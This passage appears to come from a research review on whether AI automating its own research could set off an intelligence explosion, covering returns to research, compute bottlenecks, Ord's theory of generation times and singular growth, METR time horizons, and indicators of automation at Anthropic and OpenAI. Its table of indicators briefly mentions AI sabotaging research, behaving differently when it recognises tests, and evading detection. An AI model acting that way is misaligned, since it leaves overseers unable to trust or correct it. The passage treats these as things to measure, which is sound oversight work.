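In the baseline version, the inputs to research are compute and labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value labour easily replaces compute, and an explosion looks possible. In the "frontier experiments" version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and those experiments need more compute as the models grow. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing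 without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The baseline result is also insecure. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but that is hard to accept for this one.

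Whether the feedback loop would sustain itself depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large-scale results. If a test using a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would loosen the compute constraint.

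More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. It would then allow more experiments as well as more researchers, so progress could accelerate even with σ below 1. The frontier version rules out this route to acceleration by assuming that more efficient software improves the largest training run just as much, which leaves experiments at the frontier as scarce as before.

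A ceiling on the speed of software progress can also be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that one standard formula, with σ at about 0.83, would let unlimited superintelligent labour speed up software progress about 30 times. Progress could not accelerate beyond that, but ten years of progress at today's pace would take four months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the calculation assumes today's balance between compute and labour is the right starting point. If a company had the same chips but only one slow employee, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could bring only a modest speed-up, although hiring a normal staff might do better than that.

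### Two conditions instead of one

A single r also treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead divides research into tasks and tracks progress in capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

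If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more of the tasks, the tasks that still need people limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at almost no cost and the human staff concentrate on the rest. If every task is strictly necessary, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone. Tadepalli's main assumption allows some flexibility between tasks, which raises the limit to several hundred times, but research can't go faster than that until AI can do more of the tasks.

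If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. AI can do nearly everything, but the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so it can't keep up as new ideas get harder to find. Both kinds of progress therefore have to be fast enough, and each has its own version of r.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. One of his sources for software efficiency growth is the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which fell about 3.2-fold a year after excluding hardware improvements. Pooling this with three studies of training efficiency gives an r of 1.07. For capability, he uses the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, which gives 3.45. Taken at face value, these figures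 meet both conditions, though the first is only 7 per cent above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random, 200,000 times, from the range the evidence allows. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of draws.

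The near-even split would probably shift against an explosion if the model included experiments. It includes compute for running AI researchers but not for testing their ideas, so it leaves out the constraint that separated Whitfill and Wu's two versions. The model also leaves out a factor that favours an explosion, because it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive the explosion.

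### Loops that strengthen one another

Software research could fall short of the threshold alone but pass it in combination with the two chip loops that Forethought distinguishes. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study such networks of loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues, who build on that work, explain that the network's "dominant eigenvalue", a number that combines every direct and indirect effect, has to exceed 1. This test replaces the one based on the strength of a single loop.

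In the earlier case, with r at 0.8, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises dA/dt, the absolute speed of progress, by 0.8 per cent. Acceleration needs more than 1 per cent, so software falls short by 0.2. Suppose hardware research falls short by 0.3. Two loops that are each too weak can still accelerate together if the product of their effects on one another exceeds the product of their shortfalls, which is 0.06 here. If a 1 per cent improvement in either one speeds up the other by 0.3 per cent, the product is 0.09 and both accelerate. If it speeds up the other by only 0.2 per cent, the product is 0.04 and both slow down. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well enough to say whether the loops would accelerate or slow down.

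Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues add that there is no good evidence on which tasks would be hard to automate, or for how long.

The same mathematics applies to companies that learn from one another. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the network consists of research organisations that share ideas, software and staff. Each of them can be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it. An auditor who correctly found one company's internal loop too weak would then be wrong to conclude the same about the industry.

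### How strong the loop is today

Most of these estimates are about what would happen after full automation, or if recent trends continued. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points to the score. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a gain of four and a half points would therefore have to more than double research effort, or raise it by more than about 15 per cent per point.

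They compare this with what engineers report. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic staff surveyed during that period said that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if AI had given them no help at the start, their productivity would have risen by only 9 per cent per point. On these figures, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but it would have to double research effort for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

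The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to sustain itself.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI help doubled productivity over the first twelve points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

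One experiment suggests why the loop might be weaker than the surveys imply. METR researchers paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model and compared the results with what human contributors achieved for the same money. The agents quickly found improvements at low cost, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people kept producing gains for longer. The experiment covered only one task, and newer agents may improve further before their gains level off.

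Naam estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which is more pessimistic than most of these estimates. He expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point but thinks diminishing returns would still hold them back without a major conceptual breakthrough. In the terms used here, he expects r to stay below 1 even after full automation.

His figure of a five- to tenfold shortfall is more plausible for the loop as it runs today, where it overlaps with the three and a half to seven that the METR survey implies, than for a fully automated loop, where it looks too pessimistic. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for full automation, after their division by three, would have to be only about 1.6 to 2.5 times higher to reach 1, and the version based on OpenAI's budget about three times higher. A shortfall of five to ten appears only near the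 bottom of their ranges.

Naam's main evidence is that AI models find real research harder than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of its internal research tasks without help when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes, and about 80 per cent when they would take around 15 minutes. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected one recent OpenAI model to complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about four hours, 16 times as long. He grants that the two sets of tasks differ.

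This evidence helps estimate when full automation might arrive, but it is very weak evidence about what would follow, including whether r is above or below 1. If real tasks always lag benchmark tasks by a factor of 16, the length of task that AI systems can handle must double four more times. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, about 131 days per doubling, that would delay full automation by about 17 months.

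### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, that such growth is rare, and that defenders of the hypothesis, including Chalmers, haven't given strong enough reasons to expect it. He points to ideas getting harder to find, research bottlenecks and physical limits on computing. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

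Solid evidence supports his point about ideas. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But ideas can get much harder to find even in a field where r is well above 1. An 18-fold rise in research is just over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, which makes r for chips roughly 5. Progress in chips didn't explode, because transistors don't do research. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the estimates for AI, since Bloom and colleagues measured research by total spending, which includes equipment as well as labour.

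Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure them, and if the frontier version of their model is right, Thorstad's conclusion follows for software alone. Physical limits will certainly end any acceleration eventually, so the useful question is how much progress is possible before then. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before AI learned as efficiently as people do, with perhaps more to gain after that. That is about 13 doublings, and the case with r at 1.4 needed only nine to make progress ten times faster. Their estimate is speculative, but the true figure would have to be much lower for physical limits to prevent a tenfold speed-up.

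The argument from linear gains depends on how one measures performance. An exponential improvement in efficiency can appear as a linear gain on a rating scale, and r describes efficiency. So Thorstad may well be right that machines will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but progress could still accelerate for a year or two, which would meet the definition Chan and colleagues use.

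### Data that would narrow r

In Tadepalli's analysis, the most valuable missing number is how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both his conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for all his other inputs together. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest growth did. Developers could publish the rate for their own models without revealing how they achieved the savings.

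The breakdown of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want would also help, because the threshold depends partly on how that spending is split. They found no data on how much is spent on running AI researchers. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that compute took 59 per cent of research spending, or about 75 per cent after Ho and Whitfill's adjustments. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 2.4 with a compute share of 59 per cent and 4 with a share of 75 per cent.

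Better accounts wouldn't show whether labour can replace compute, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead of human ones to reduce the cost. A survey would be even cheaper. It could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

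Another experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in very large ones. If they usually did, the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be much less convincing. The test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could carry it out.

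## Which growth curve would count, and how the measure affects the answer

Even an exact value of r would not show what kind of curve AI progress would follow. In the standard equation, accelerating progress always goes to infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes largely from treating the feedback as continuous. If each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, progress can accelerate for ever and still be finite on every date. The shape of the curve also depends on how people measure AI, because the same series of systems can accelerate on one scale and improve steadily on another.

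### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Let A be a measure of AI capability and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Growth is exponential if the speed is proportional to the level:

dA/dt = kA

Every doubling then takes the same time. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, eventually passes every fixed value, so that A overtakes every exponential curve. Economists usually model this by raising A to a power above 1:

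dA/dt = kA^p, with p > 1

Ord writes the power p as r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research effort, λ/β. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1.

If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, all the later ones together take another two, so A passes every finite level before the end of year four. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular.

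Another equation gives growth that is super-exponential without being singular:

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate is now k log A, which has no upper limit. Log A grows exponentially, so A squares at regular intervals. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. After ten years it has more than a thousand digits, but it is finite at every date.

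| Equation | How doubling times shrink | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = kA | They stay constant | Exponential |
| dA/dt = kA log A | Roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Super-exponential, not singular |
| dA/dt = kA² | As 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | Singular |

The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 … adds up to 2. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 … grows without limit, but so slowly that its first million terms add up to about 14.

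Among continuous equations of this kind, kA log A is a rare case because it produces no singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity, and that any power of A above 1 produces one. Ord describes how the rare case might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, the speed of progress is kA log A. Duplicated work could easily make progress deviate from this formula.

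A singular curve can also be almost impossible to recognise early. With p = 1.01, it grows 169-fold in the time an exponential with the same starting level and speed grows 148-fold, a gap of 14 per cent. If that growth took five years, the singularity would still be 95 years away.

### Loops that run in steps

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. In Ord's example, the two are 30 metres apart and each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for the rise to seem smooth and for engineers to ignore the steps.

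The steps in AI research are often much longer. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the developer instead builds one new system a year, each adding A² to the level of the last, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. By year six it exceeds ten trillion, but it never reaches infinity, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total, however large each gain is. Singular growth needs infinitely many turns of the loop before some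 date, so the generation time, the length of one full turn, has to shrink towards zero.

It also has to shrink fast enough. Ord's theorem says that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains from each turn add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of turns can finish by any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, however many turns take place. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish within that total time, and their gains raise A past every level.

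A loop that easily meets one condition but narrowly fails the other does not produce a singularity. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first turn, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1 and the first turn takes a year, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, just after the second year ends, to a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the lengths of the turns add up to infinity. In the second loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100 years, but a year before then A has risen by only about 461.

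People living through the first loop would have far more reason for alarm. "Singular" describes where a curve ends up if it continues forever, so it is a poor guide to how drastic the next few years will be.

### Two worked examples

Chalmers's speed explosion, in which speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, meets both conditions. The generation times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. If speed starts at 1, the gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which have no finite total. The singularity therefore comes at the end of year four.

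A minimum generation time would prevent computer speed from becoming infinite at year four. If no turn can take less than an eighth of a year, about six and a half weeks, the first five turns still shrink by half each time, from two years to an eighth of a year. They leave computers 32 times as fast after 3.875 years. Speed then doubles every eighth of a year, making computers 64 times as fast at year four and 16,384 times as fast at year five. This exponential growth of 256-fold a year is fast enough to meet some definitions of an intelligence explosion. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He expects steady exponential growth while people do the research, then super-exponential growth while AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, he expects a faster exponential and finally a plateau.

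The example simplifies a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which also accounts for spending. The model assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once there is an equal amount of AI research capacity. The date of the singularity then depends on how much a developer spends. A developer whose yearly budget could, at starting prices, buy AI research capacity equal to the whole human computer science community would reach the singularity in 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget, it would take 21.51 years, less than five times as long. Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before capacity became infinite, but still considered a hundredfold increase in research capacity very likely along the way.

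Ord credits Moravec with showing that a singularity doesn't require computers to double in speed each generation, and that it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If each generation takes correspondingly less time, all of them together take about 1.64 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

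The other example is a capability measure, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A is about 310 times its starting level after a year and grows another 263,000-fold in the second year. This growth is super-exponential, because its rate eventually passes any fixed percentage, but it is not singular, because two years contain only 24 monthly gains, each of them finite. Ord gives the smooth version as A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite for every t.

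An observer who had seen growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the first three months couldn't know that the pattern would continue. The curve A = (1 − t/3.7)^(−0.32), with t in months, grows by 11, 16 and 33 per cent over the same period, then reaches infinity about three weeks into the fourth month. Very few AI measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two sets of figures.

### What depends on the scale

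The discussion so far has assumed that A is a number everyone agrees on. In practice, these models most often use efficiency, or how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion and leaves out any gain in intelligence. Modelling intelligence itself is harder because people disagree about what it is, and even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them.

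In chess, the choice of measure determines whether the same progress looks linear or exponential. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold every four years, which is exponential growth. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when the contrast may come from the rating system.

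General measures of AI have the same problem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points, so exponential growth in efficiency produces only linear growth in the score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that exponential growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with better software, could produce linear or exponential growth in capabilities, or anything in between. Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration strictly needs an extra term for any bend in the relationship between efficiency and capability. They set this term to about zero because capability has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. If that line bent upwards, index scores could accelerate while efficiency improved at a constant rate.

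The same growth may therefore be super-exponential on one scale and slower than exponential on another, with both descriptions correct. In the monthly example, A = e^(0.05t²), and its percentage growth rate rises every month. The logarithm of A is 0.05t², which grows only as the square of time, so its percentage growth rate falls every month.

Singular growth is more robust to a change of measure. If A passes every finite number by the end of year four, so does its logarithm. In Solomonoff's series, taking logarithms to base 2 turns 2, 4, 8 and 16 into 1, 2, 3 and 4, but infinitely many of these steps still fit into four years. The same holds for any two measures that can only go to infinity together. Generation time doesn't depend on the scale because it can be measured with a calendar, whereas a doubling on one scale may be a gain of only a few points on another, so doubling time does depend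 on it.

A speed-up in calendar time also stays the same when the scale changes. Suppose human researchers would have taken ten years to get from one AI system to a much better one, and AI help cuts this to one year. The speed-up is tenfold whether the gap is measured as 30 points or a factor of a thousand. Chan and colleagues' definition, in which years of advances arrive in months, therefore depends less on the scale than one based on super-exponential growth. Ord adds that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed. However, estimating the ten years requires extending the trend from before AI help, and a straight line on one scale may give a different estimate from a straight line on another.

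### When a time horizon goes to infinity

METR's time horizon seems to avoid arbitrary units, because it measures AI in human working time. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI agents and skilled professionals, and records how long the successful professionals take. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the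 rest.

A system could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argue that a system able to do everything human experts can, with at least a 50 per cent success rate, would by definition have an infinite 50 per cent horizon. They conclude that, if anyone ever builds such a system, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

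Steady progress can produce this result without any feedback loop. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, and developers cut this by 0.1 percentage points every month. The 50 per cent horizon rises from 69 hours to 138 after five months, 693 after nine and infinity after ten. Over the same ten months, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises in a straight line from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears when a different one is used. The agent has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but it may still learn slowly, lack originality or fail at harder problems outside the test.

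*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that the error rate may never reach zero. If any chance of an unrecoverable mistake remains, the agent will fail at a long enough task, so its horizon stays finite. The objection is sound for tasks that are long because they have many steps, but weaker for tasks that take people a long time because they are difficult, since a more capable system might find a short solution. METR's longer tasks tend to both have more steps and be harder, so it is hard to tell from its data which of the two is holding agents back.

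Changing the definition of the horizon can greatly change the result. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, replaced the 50 per cent mark with the success rate of METR's human testers, which also falls on longer tasks. The new horizon is the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than those testers. It doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about seven months for the usual horizon over the same period. A singular curve fitted the new horizon better than an exponential one, while an exponential curve fitted the usual horizon better. On the new measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That figure falls to 36 minutes if well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post cautions against reading much into the larger number.

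Even with ordinary time horizons, equal proportional increases don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if difficulty also hardly changed across a range of new tasks, horizons could rise sharply without any change in the pace of AI research.

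### Tests that work on a short, noisy record

Fitting several curves to the same data and choosing the best fit is the least reliable test. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models, whose horizons fitted an exponential very well, and they declined to try more flexible curves. A double exponential will almost always fit at least as well as an ordinary exponential, because it includes the ordinary one as a special case. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data, put the turning point for the models' basic abilities just after September 2024, and predicted a plateau in the near future. METR later found that Anthropic's models had roughly doubled their pace, which makes that plateau look unlikely, but the original data could not have ruled it out.

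Forecasts that assume a particular curve are just as fragile. One well-known model of AI timelines includes a number for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR (2026) reports that changing this number can move the predicted arrival of an AI system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

Testing for a change of pace is more promising because it doesn't require knowing where the curve will end. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) created artificial benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method detected the change about three months later. A real acceleration may be gradual, which would take longer to detect. In Chan and colleagues' example with r at about 1.4, software after ten and a half months is only 1.6 times as good as it would have been if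 every doubling had taken as long as the first. Errors in METR's time horizons have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is enough to hide that difference. After 14 months the gap is nearly fourfold and hard to miss. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so the test gives about three months' warning. Combining results from many models would give more warning.

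Single measurements are much weaker evidence. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that range covers about two years of progress. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A fair test of pace requires people to choose the scale before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick a scale that shows acceleration, or take logarithms to hide it. Recording the time between fixed levels avoids part of this problem. If AI systems took 14 months to get from a set pass mark on one test to a set pass mark on a harder test, and then 5 months to reach the next one, rescaling the scores wouldn't change those times. But the two intervals are comparable only if the gaps between the pass marks are about the same size, and judging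 that again requires a scale.

Generation times need no such judgement. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report them, especially for pre-training and for post-training that rewards answers a computer can check. A fall from twelve months to six and then to three would be direct evidence that the feedback loop was speeding up. It would not show that growth was heading for a singularity, because the next generation might also take three months. Developers would also need a common rule for when a new generation begins, because a company that updates its models every week could otherwise report a generation time of seven days.

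## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Generation times and capability scores measure the feedback loop's output. AI's share of the research labour that goes into the loop may rise earlier, but the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are only loosely related to research. Acceleration depends on uplift, the factor by which AI help raises the output of a person or organisation. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but most estimates of uplift for individual technical workers range from about 1.4 to 4.

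### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Ten relate to how much of the research AI does. The other four (planted sabotage, misalignment tests, faulty output and subversion incidents) relate to how much human oversight the research needs and gets.

| Indicator | What it records | How it can mislead |
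|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | What AI can do on set tasks, such as replicating a paper | Real research has vaguer goals, and the model may have seen the answers in training |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Which of the three does best on the same tasks | The gap depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to subvert its research | It doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
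| Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as cheating or sabotage | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score | Larger training runs can produce the gain without any AI research |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported use of AI and gains from it | People misjudge their gains and forget tasks they no longer do |
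| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Time tracking | How researchers divide their hours | Software can't see thinking, and new company priorities also shift the hours |
| Faulty output | The share of AI-made code and analysis with defects | Checks built to catch human errors may miss AI ones |
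| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | AI may evade detection, or may only have misread an instruction |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Compute by use | How much goes to training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Customer demand changes the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | How far spending has moved from people to machines | Bigger training runs and dearer chips raise it too |
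| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Approval may be a formality, or exceptions easy to get |

Some of these measures are much more informative in pairs. For example, if compute's share of spending rises, a company may be training bigger models or running more AI systems to do research, and a breakdown of compute by use would help show which.

Headcount is probably the easiest measure to misread. People become more valuable while AI can do everything except a few tasks that only they can do, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that headcount could stay high or even rise until AI can do those tasks too. A company might be hiring quickly right up to the point where it needs almost no human researchers.

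A small rise in AI's share can also speed up research a great deal, because the tasks that still need people limit the pace. If AI does its share instantly, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent halves the work left for people and so doubles the speed of research, but it would look like noise on a chart of the automated share.

Most of the data would also come from the companies, which might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene. Outside auditors could check some of it, but only if companies first agreed on definitions, which greatly affect the figures published so far.

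### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the share of lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure is conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. However, a line counts the same whether an engineer specified exactly what it should do or left the whole design to Claude.

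A more demanding measure is the share of research and engineering work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite in their paper on intelligence explosions. So in the spring of 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code while people still closely directed nearly all of the work. This measure is a better guide to automation than the code share, but it depends on where a company draws the line between high-level and ordinary supervision, which could easily differ between companies.

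OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, counts tasks instead. In October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates are for tasks that the agents finished on their own. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task in that report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

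An average of this kind can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of everything else. If monitoring grows from 5 per cent of the tasks researchers delegate to 43 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 23 per cent to 46 per cent. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). It would take a very large shift to explain all of it. The average can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

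The gap between kinds of task in that example is realistic. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved coding systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

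OpenAI's figures on agent use are much more dramatic. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends a night pursuing a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a good one.

### From eight times the code to research output

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, 20 of them on coding and 20 on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 22.5 hours and the researcher's output rises by only 78 per cent. Even if coding became instant, the project would still take 20 hours, so output could at most double.

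In computing, this limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it as Claude produced more code and human code review became a new bottleneck.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the 40-hour example, total code can at most double, because the number of projects can at most double and each needs a fixed amount of code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be putting more code into each piece of work, but the figure doesn't measure how valuable the extra code is.

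Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to answer this with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both code and other work:

Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If C grows by a factor of M and N stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

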